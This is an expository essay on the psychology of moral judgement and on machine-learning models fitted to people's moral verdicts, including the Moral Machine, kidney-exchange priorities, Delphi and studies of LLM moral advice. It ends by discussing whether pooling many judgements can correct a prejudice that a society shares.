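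Levine and colleagues think people universalize only some of the time. Asked why an act was wrong, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77 per cent of answers about cases like overfishing, but in only 29 per cent of answers about unfairness. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad and colleagues asked when people may jump a queue at a deli, an airport or a single bathroom. Of the questions about consequences, the best predictor of disapproval was how bad things would be if people could always jump the queue for that sort of reason.

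### What the neighbour would have agreed to

Some people think it acceptable to break a rule if those affected would have consented, a way of judging that psychologists call virtual bargaining. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. If the neighbour would put up with a blue house for $20,000, an offer of $1 million leaves plenty for both of them, but an offer of $5,000 is too small for any deal they could both accept.

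*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews the results. Many participants approved of taking the money, but their approval depended on whether the sum could compensate the neighbour. They approved more often if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. They also thought it better to pay the neighbour than to give the money to charity or to someone else whose property had been damaged in the same way. A model that only adds up benefits would not predict this preference for the neighbour over the charity, nor would a model with a fixed rule about property predict that the size of the offer matters.

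Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun ran five online experiments on judgements of this kind with 3,636 people. In a lottery game, a player could release extra tickets by destroying someone else's ticket without permission. Most people thought it was best to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with its owner, rather than leave it alone, keep all the extra tickets, or give tickets worth even more to a third player.

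Young children also understand that agreement can change what people owe each other. In one study, three- and five-year-olds agreed to play a game with a puppet, which later left. The children protested least when the puppet had asked to leave and they had agreed.

But if people work out what is right by imagining a bargain, their verdict may reflect the existing balance of power. Le Pargneux and Cushman wrote 12 stories in which one of two people had to do something unpleasant, such as letting a colleague get out of a shared cab first. The two differed only in bargaining power, because one had less to lose if they failed to agree. In five experiments, participants' moral judgements favoured the stronger party. Rawls had objected to the same drawback in Braithwaite's bargaining solution for Luke and Matthew.

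### Choosing between methods

Levine, Chater and colleagues propose in *Resource-rational contractualism* that ordinary moral thinking approximates the agreement people would reach if they had unlimited time to negotiate, since nobody can negotiate over everything, even in imagination. Imagining a bargain or universalizing takes effort but gives a fairly accurate answer, while following a rule or a precedent is quicker and less accurate. People should therefore use rules when little is at stake and think harder when a lot is.

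Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, tested this by varying the stakes in dilemmas like the one about the blue house. The theory's most distinctive prediction, that people switch between rules and bargaining, held for about a third of participants. Another third always bargained, and the rest always followed the rule. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use, because they prefer some kinds of judgement to others and their quick verdicts often persist after further thought.

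The theory needs predictions like the one about stakes to be testable. If rules, calculations of benefit and imagined agreements all count as approximations to the same ideal bargain, a defender could explain almost any single verdict after the fact.

### Do learned intuitions deserve trust?

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that if moral intuitions come from learning, we should have a higher opinion of them, because ordinary learning can achieve so much (*Moral Learning*, Railton, 2017). For example, a resting rat's brain replays its routes through a maze and begins to construct short cuts the rat has never taken. Human feelings about what to do may likewise draw on a great deal of experience that we can't put into words.

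Railton's best-known example is a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt used to show that moral feelings can be stubborn and unreasoned. A brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once, use several kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why. Railton replies that the two were playing Russian roulette with their relationship and got lucky. He argues that people who sense the danger aren't being stupid merely because they can't explain it.

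Greene answers that learning produces good intuitions only if the examples are representative and the feedback matches the values we really hold. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean and badly on a frozen lake. Philosophers' cases are often like the frozen lake, because acts in them don't have their usual results. In ordinary life, pushing someone off a bridge almost never saves five lives, so an intuition trained there may be right about whether pushing people off bridges is generally a bad idea, which is a different question from the one the philosopher is asking. When whole communities disagree, the problem is the feedback, because each side has spent years rewarding its own members for feeling as they do.

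Railton himself says that learned responses can be only as good as the experience behind them, and Greene calls his disagreement with Railton one of emphasis. They differ over who has the burden of proof. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* sides with Greene on this, arguing that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give some reason to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

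Greene's argument seems right for strange cases. Even Railton's defence of the verdict on Mark and Julie supports only the claim that they took a foolish risk, not that they would have done wrong had there been no risk. For divisive cases, the argument is less damaging to intuition in particular, because it also applies to deliberate reasoning. In Greene's own example, a rat keeps eating a tasty food that contains a slow poison. Bad feedback misleads the rat whether it acts from habit or plans ahead, though a planner could correct its plans if it found out about the poison. Similarly, people who have learned to count only their own side's losses will reason carefully to the wrong conclusion. They need better values or better information, and thinking harder won't supply either by itself.

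Nichols's defence of common morality has a similar limit. The child on the stairs draws a reasonable conclusion about her father's rule, but as May notes, what parents and society treat as a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. In learning theory, this is the problem of wrong labels, and experiments on how people learn can't solve it.

### Different reasoning, same verdict

Experiments can rule out some accounts of how people reach their verdicts, but it is much harder to show which of the remaining accounts is correct. For example, someone who thinks only about what John's hook will actually do has no reason to care whether the neighbours want one, so an experiment can rule out that account by showing that people do care.

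Averages can hide how individuals judge. In a further experiment, Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about John six times, with different numbers of interested neighbours. Fifty-five per cent always approved, 18 per cent never did, and 27 per cent changed their verdict. If all of that last group switched at the danger point, overall approval would fall from 82 to 55 per cent. Most people ignored the number of neighbours, but a smooth curve drawn through the averages would make everybody look moderately sensitive to it. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted their formula only to the people who changed their verdicts. The formula fitted better with other participants' estimates of the damage to the lake than with an idealised version, which is some evidence that people were thinking about that damage.

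Yet those people may have been asking whether the other holidaymakers would agree to let John use the hook, rather than universalizing. Neighbours who don't want a hook have no reason to object, but those who are forgoing one to protect the fish may well refuse to let him be the exception. If the hook can't endanger the fish, nobody has grounds to refuse. Virtual bargaining thus predicts the same changes in approval as universalization, and Levine and colleagues accept that their study can't exclude it. Le Pargneux adds that even where virtual bargaining fits people's verdicts, it is unclear whether they imagine offers and counter-offers or go straight to an arrangement that looks fair.

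Bargaining and universalization should lead to different judgements if John offers to share his extra catch. The neighbours might gladly accept, so using the hook would be acceptable under bargaining. But if everyone felt free to use the hook and share the catch, the fish would still die out, so using it would be wrong under universalization.

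## Models trained on collected moral judgements

In the experiments with John's hook, researchers started with rival theories and looked for cases where the theories conflict. Researchers can also start with the verdicts and fit a model to them, as in the toy table of lies and broken promises. One early network was trained on 59 cases, and later models have been trained on millions.

### Jack, Jill and the imposed burden

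The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, probably the best-known particularist, thinks people can tell right from wrong without moral principles. When critics asked how anyone could learn to do that, he suggested that artificial neural networks might help explain it. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training gradually changes the strengths until the network gives the desired answers, and nobody writes a moral rule into it. Guarini built one, the Moral Case Classifier, and looked inside it to see whether Dancy was right.

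The network receives a case one phrase at a time, with phrases for details such as who acts, whether they kill or allow someone to die, and why. Eight input units encode each phrase as a pattern of numbers and feed 24 hidden units, which feed a single output unit. The network also copies the hidden units' values and feeds them back in with the next phrase, which gives it a short memory. Guarini trained the network to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. The cases combined two people (Jack and Jill), two acts, six motives and eight consequences. He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

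Some of the cases resemble Judith Thomson's famous example in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself, and Thomson compared doing so to ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini trained the network to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, but allowing someone to die for the same purpose as permissible.

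He then tested the network on cases outside its training set. It classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless pattern and kept only the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. A simple set of weights would behave the same way. If killing counts −3, allowing to die −1 and escaping a burden +2, then killing to escape a burden totals −1 and allowing to die to escape one totals +1.

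A particularist could reply that killing to escape a burden counts as an indivisible whole, whatever effect its parts have in other cases. To answer this, Guarini treated each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, using the values of the network's 24 hidden units as coordinates. The direction in which the points differed most separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing or revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, and self-defence or the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. A killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases as a group, although the network's final answer was "impermissible". That would be puzzling if the combination worked as a whole. Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against the act and escape in its favour throughout the network, but escape has more weight in the hidden units and killing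 more at the output.

He calls such a rule a contributory standard. It specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much. Planning, for instance, might make a bank robber's killings worse, while in a just war it might make killing less bad by keeping it under control. In both cases killing still counts against the act. Dancy rejects even these standards. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper on such networks, adds that a useful standard has to be surveyable, meaning limited in length and complexity. It also questions whether Dancy's view can explain why we find some cases more alike than others.

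The network is good evidence that a learner without explicit principles can end up with something much like them, but it is weaker evidence about moral reasons themselves. All 37 killings to escape a burden came out impermissible, and all 37 cases of allowing death for that purpose came out permissible. Because the cases were so orderly, the network had little chance to learn that the same feature can count for an act in one setting and against it in another, as a joke can at a dinner and a funeral. A particularist would want to see it trained on cases where that happens.

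### Features that people already think matter

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a more general version of the method that uses features philosophers or psychologists consider morally relevant. The trained model can output a verdict, a degree of wrongness or a probability that the act is wrong. They want it to be interpretable, since in ethics we usually expect reasons as well as answers.

In a single domain such as kidney transplants, some features are obvious, such as how urgently the patient needs the organ and how likely her body is to reject it. Others are debatable, such as whether she once gave a large sum to medical research. A general system would need features that apply in many domains, and Conitzer and his co-authors suggest starting with lists such as Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph's five moral foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

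Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, describes an early attempt by the group to predict how people rate acts on a five-point scale. The group used methods like those that recommend films, which estimate one person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The best method was right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because always predicting the most common rating would be right more than 20 per cent of the time unless all five ratings were equally common.

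Conitzer gives several reasons for wanting a program to make moral decisions, two of which apply to the best-studied examples. A self-driving car may have to choose between two collisions before its passenger can react. A kidney exchange may have too many possible ways to match donors and patients for a committee to compare them all, though people can review the program's choice before acting on it.

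### Whom should the car hit?

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which characters die. The 20 kinds of character include girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs. The site has collected about forty million decisions.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. One of their models gives every kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side. If the totals are v₁ and v₂, the probability that a person saves the first group is

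e^v₁ / (e^v₁ + e^v₂).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Another model uses only whether the car has to swerve and whether the pedestrians are crossing illegally. A hybrid adds information about who the pedestrians are. The researchers fitted each model to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
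|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with further principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Estimated ceiling | 80.4% |

There is a ceiling because people disagree. If 70 out of 100 visitors swerve in some dilemma, a model that gives a single answer gets at least 30 of them wrong. (The estimate is probably a little high, since the researchers calculated it from the same answers it was supposed to predict.)

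To improve the hybrid, Agrawal and colleagues compared its predictions with the neural network's rather than with people's raw choices. With this much data, the largest errors against the raw choices are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas between 11 and 26 per cent did. The neural network's predictions smooth out such oddities. The comparison showed that the hybrid sometimes predicted that people would save an animal over a human who was crossing illegally, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the human's higher value. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, which worked well except when the human was a criminal.

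A new experiment confirmed the exception. When people chose between a human and a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other humans. In another experiment, people mostly excused children who crossed illegally alone but were less forgiving when an adult was with them. So a network can help researchers find patterns they can then state in words and test. The extra principles raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but the resulting model predicts as well as the network, and people can read it.

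A model of the average visitor may describe few actual visitors. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted separate weights for each person on 18 features, such as being young or being a doctor. They used each person's first eight answers to predict the next five. Eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model assumes that each person's weights vary around those of a group, and uses the group's weights to help estimate what the person's own answers leave uncertain. Its predictions improved as they added more people, while those of a model that treated everyone as unrelated didn't, because it couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's. Visitors also took longer over dilemmas in which the model rated the two options nearly equal, which suggests that it captured something about what makes a dilemma hard.

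### Letting the models vote

Even with a model of each person's values, a self-driving car must make a single decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted weights on 23 features for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They then averaged the weights so that in an emergency the car could choose the option with the highest average score. They proved that, with the averaged weights, all the common voting rules accept that option as a winner.

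Averaging gives more influence to people with strong preferences than a vote does. If one person prefers option A by 3 points and two people prefer option B by 1 point each, A wins on average by a third of a point, although the majority prefers B. Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this changes the result by simulating votes among the individual models. The average model chose the same option as the simulated vote 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten.

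The shortcut is a good substitute for a vote among the models, but these figures don't measure whether the models vote as the visitors would. Each visitor had made only about 14 choices. In a test with artificial voters whose values the researchers knew, 30 choices per voter were enough to pick the right winner 84 per cent of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92 per cent. A related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh collected more data from each person, though from only a few dozen donors, volunteers and staff. Many of them made up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

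### Who should get the kidney?

A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney her body would reject. In a kidney exchange, two such patients can swap donors, and longer chains are possible. The usual aim is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but several plans may achieve the same number. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgements only to break these ties, so a plan that saves more patients is always chosen over one that saves fewer, regardless of who the patients are.

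They first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should and should not consider. Age was the most common answer, with 80 people in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next, followed by general health. Only 18 people mentioned dependent children, and 9 mentioned a criminal record. The others may still have thought these relevant, since nobody asked them directly.

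The researchers used the three most popular answers to define eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in every possible pair. They chose the 30-year-old who drank rarely and was otherwise healthy in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons. The figure was 56 per cent for a 70-year-old with the same drinking history and health, and 44 per cent for a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission.

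To turn such choices into priorities, the researchers gave each type of patient a weight so that the chance of a random person preferring type i to type j is approximately

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If 90 per cent of people prefer saving a younger patient to saving an older one, the younger patient gets nine times the weight. Noothigattu and colleagues rightly object that this doesn't make saving her nine times as valuable, since 90 per cent of people might each think her claim only very slightly stronger. But the objection matters little here, because the weights only break ties, and in simulations their exact sizes made little difference as long as their order stayed the same. The order did make a large difference to patients whose combination of blood types made them hard to match.

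Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and say that a real exchange would have to consult doctors, patients and policymakers, and decide whether to ask people about drinking at all. A survey can show that most people would give a heavy drinker lower priority, but they may be wrong about how much control he had over his drinking.

### The same person, asked again

These methods assume that a person's choices show what they value. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and of their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated case.

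In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. When almost everybody agreed about a case, individuals gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial cases, they gave it 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict herself in about 24 per cent of pairs of answers (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 14 per cent of the time.

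People seem to have been torn rather than careless. They took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case), and they were least consistent when their own fitted weights made the two patients nearly equal.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, the predictions matched 80 per cent of the time for two models of the same person and 73 per cent of the time for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from 60 choices. For an artificial respondent who always followed the same rule, predictions from different sessions matched only 89 per cent of the time. The drop from 89 to 80 per cent is therefore a better measure of how much each person varied between sessions than the full 20 per cent disagreement.

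Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 participants, using patients who differed in eight features. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on each participant's choices were least accurate for those whose answers and fitted weights both changed most. The error rate for this group was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable participants, and it tended to grow with time after training.

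Some participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, and which of their answers a model should learn from depends on why. If they were getting tired, their early choices are the better guide to their values, but if they were still making up their minds, the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone and would have to ask people for their reasons.

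*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports interviews with twenty people about how they would allocate a kidney. They used different procedures as well as different weights, and many used shortcuts to simplify the comparison. Some changed their opinions or lacked confidence because they wanted information that the description left out. A weighted sum can hide how people reach their decisions and how unsure they are. For example, suppose someone gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer and considers other facts only to break a tie. A model with one very large weight would predict her choices almost perfectly, but it would wrongly describe her as adding up scores.

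### Judging cases described in words

Someone has to convert each case into numbers for the crash and kidney models, but language models can learn from ordinary descriptions. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. The best model of the time averaged 71 per cent on an ordinary test and 48 per cent on a harder one, whose examples the researchers had selected to make superficial clues less useful. ETHICS leaves out cases on which people clearly disagreed, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model handles a real dilemma.

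Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from 1.7 million human judgements. Human raters accepted 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a larger general model without this training. It took some account of context, labelling killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. But members of the public soon found that it approved of genocide if the genocide made everybody happy. Presumably most of the training examples that mentioned making everybody happy described acceptable acts, and few described atrocities.

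General chatbots now answer moral questions without separate training on labelled verdicts, and they explain their answers at length. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in his newspaper column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. This shows that the model writes persuasive moral advice, but not that the advice is good.

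Other tests vary the case to see what the verdict depends on. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it could flip their advice. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues made small changes to the wording that transformed the meaning of a case, such as changing cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" to "to shave him". People's ratings changed far more than the models' did. These results suggest that the models were too sensitive to some irrelevant differences and not sensitive enough to some relevant ones.

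The evidence on reasoning is similarly mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral examples, which contain few irrelevant details, but several models did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details hid the relevant facts. However, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that leading models could list most of the considerations in marking schemes written by people. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the particular scores may be out of date.

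### Can a majority be wrong?

A car that copied the Moral Machine's visitors perfectly would sometimes kill a criminal to save a dog. It would match people's choices better than a car that always put humans first, but few people would consider that a reason to build it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that data like the Moral Machine's reflect the values of the region they come from, and that cars designed to follow them would inherit that region's biases. It also notes that Noothigattu and colleagues called their system's decisions "credible", which is a weaker claim than calling them ethical.

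In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make the general objection that no collection of facts about what people think or do implies by itself what anyone ought to do. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. They argue that using moral philosophers' judgements instead of the public's wouldn't solve the problem, because experiments have found that irrelevant factors sway philosophers' judgements too.

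A defender of the method can agree with all this and still treat people's verdicts as evidence of what is right, just as a thermometer reading is evidence that a room is warm but doesn't make it warm. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a system that combines many people's views might be morally better than any one of those people, because individual mistakes would be "washed out in the aggregate".

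The strength of this reply depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose each judge is wrong about a fifth of cases, independently of the others, and we follow the majority. With three judges, the majority is wrong when all three are wrong (0.2³ = 0.008) or exactly two are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096), which comes to 10.4 per cent of cases. Now suppose a shared prejudice makes every judge wrong about the same tenth of cases, and each is still independently wrong about a fifth of the rest. The majority of three is then wrong in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.104, or 19.4 per cent, of cases.

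| Judges | Majority wrong, independent mistakes only | Majority wrong, with a shared prejudice as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 10.0% |

Adding more judges averages out their independent mistakes but not a prejudice they share. Pooling can even increase the error rate when most judges, but not all, have the prejudice. If seven people in ten are wrong about some kind of case, a judge picked at random is wrong 70 per cent of the time, but the majority verdict of 11 judges is wrong 92 per cent of the time. Testing the model on more verdicts from the same people wouldn't reveal the problem, as with Kant's views on marriage.

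Pooling therefore works well against the wavering that Boerstler and colleagues measured, at least where people waver at random around a sound judgement, but it doesn't correct mistakes that a whole society shares. Conitzer makes this point in Kumar's profile, saying that the same tests would have produced much more racist and sexist answers a hundred years ago, and that people a hundred years from now may think our treatment of animals completely immoral.

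Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose instead that independently justified moral principles should determine what has to be true for an act to be right, and that machine learning should help to find out whether it is true. Kant's test of a false promise, for example, depends partly on how people would behave if everyone made such promises, which data can help to establish. The proposal keeps facts and values separate, but somebody must still choose the principles, and the paper explains its choices only briefly. Philosophers disagree about principles at least as much as the public disagrees about crashes. When two principles conflict, most of us would want to know what each implies about particular cases, and would then rely on judgements like those the Moral Machine collects.

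Models can help people examine their moral judgements by showing them what those judgements have in common. Few visitors to the Moral Machine would have said in advance that a criminal counts as less than fully human, but Agrawal and colleagues found this pattern in their answers. People can now consider whether they accept it, and anyone who rejects it has reason to distrust some of their own answers.
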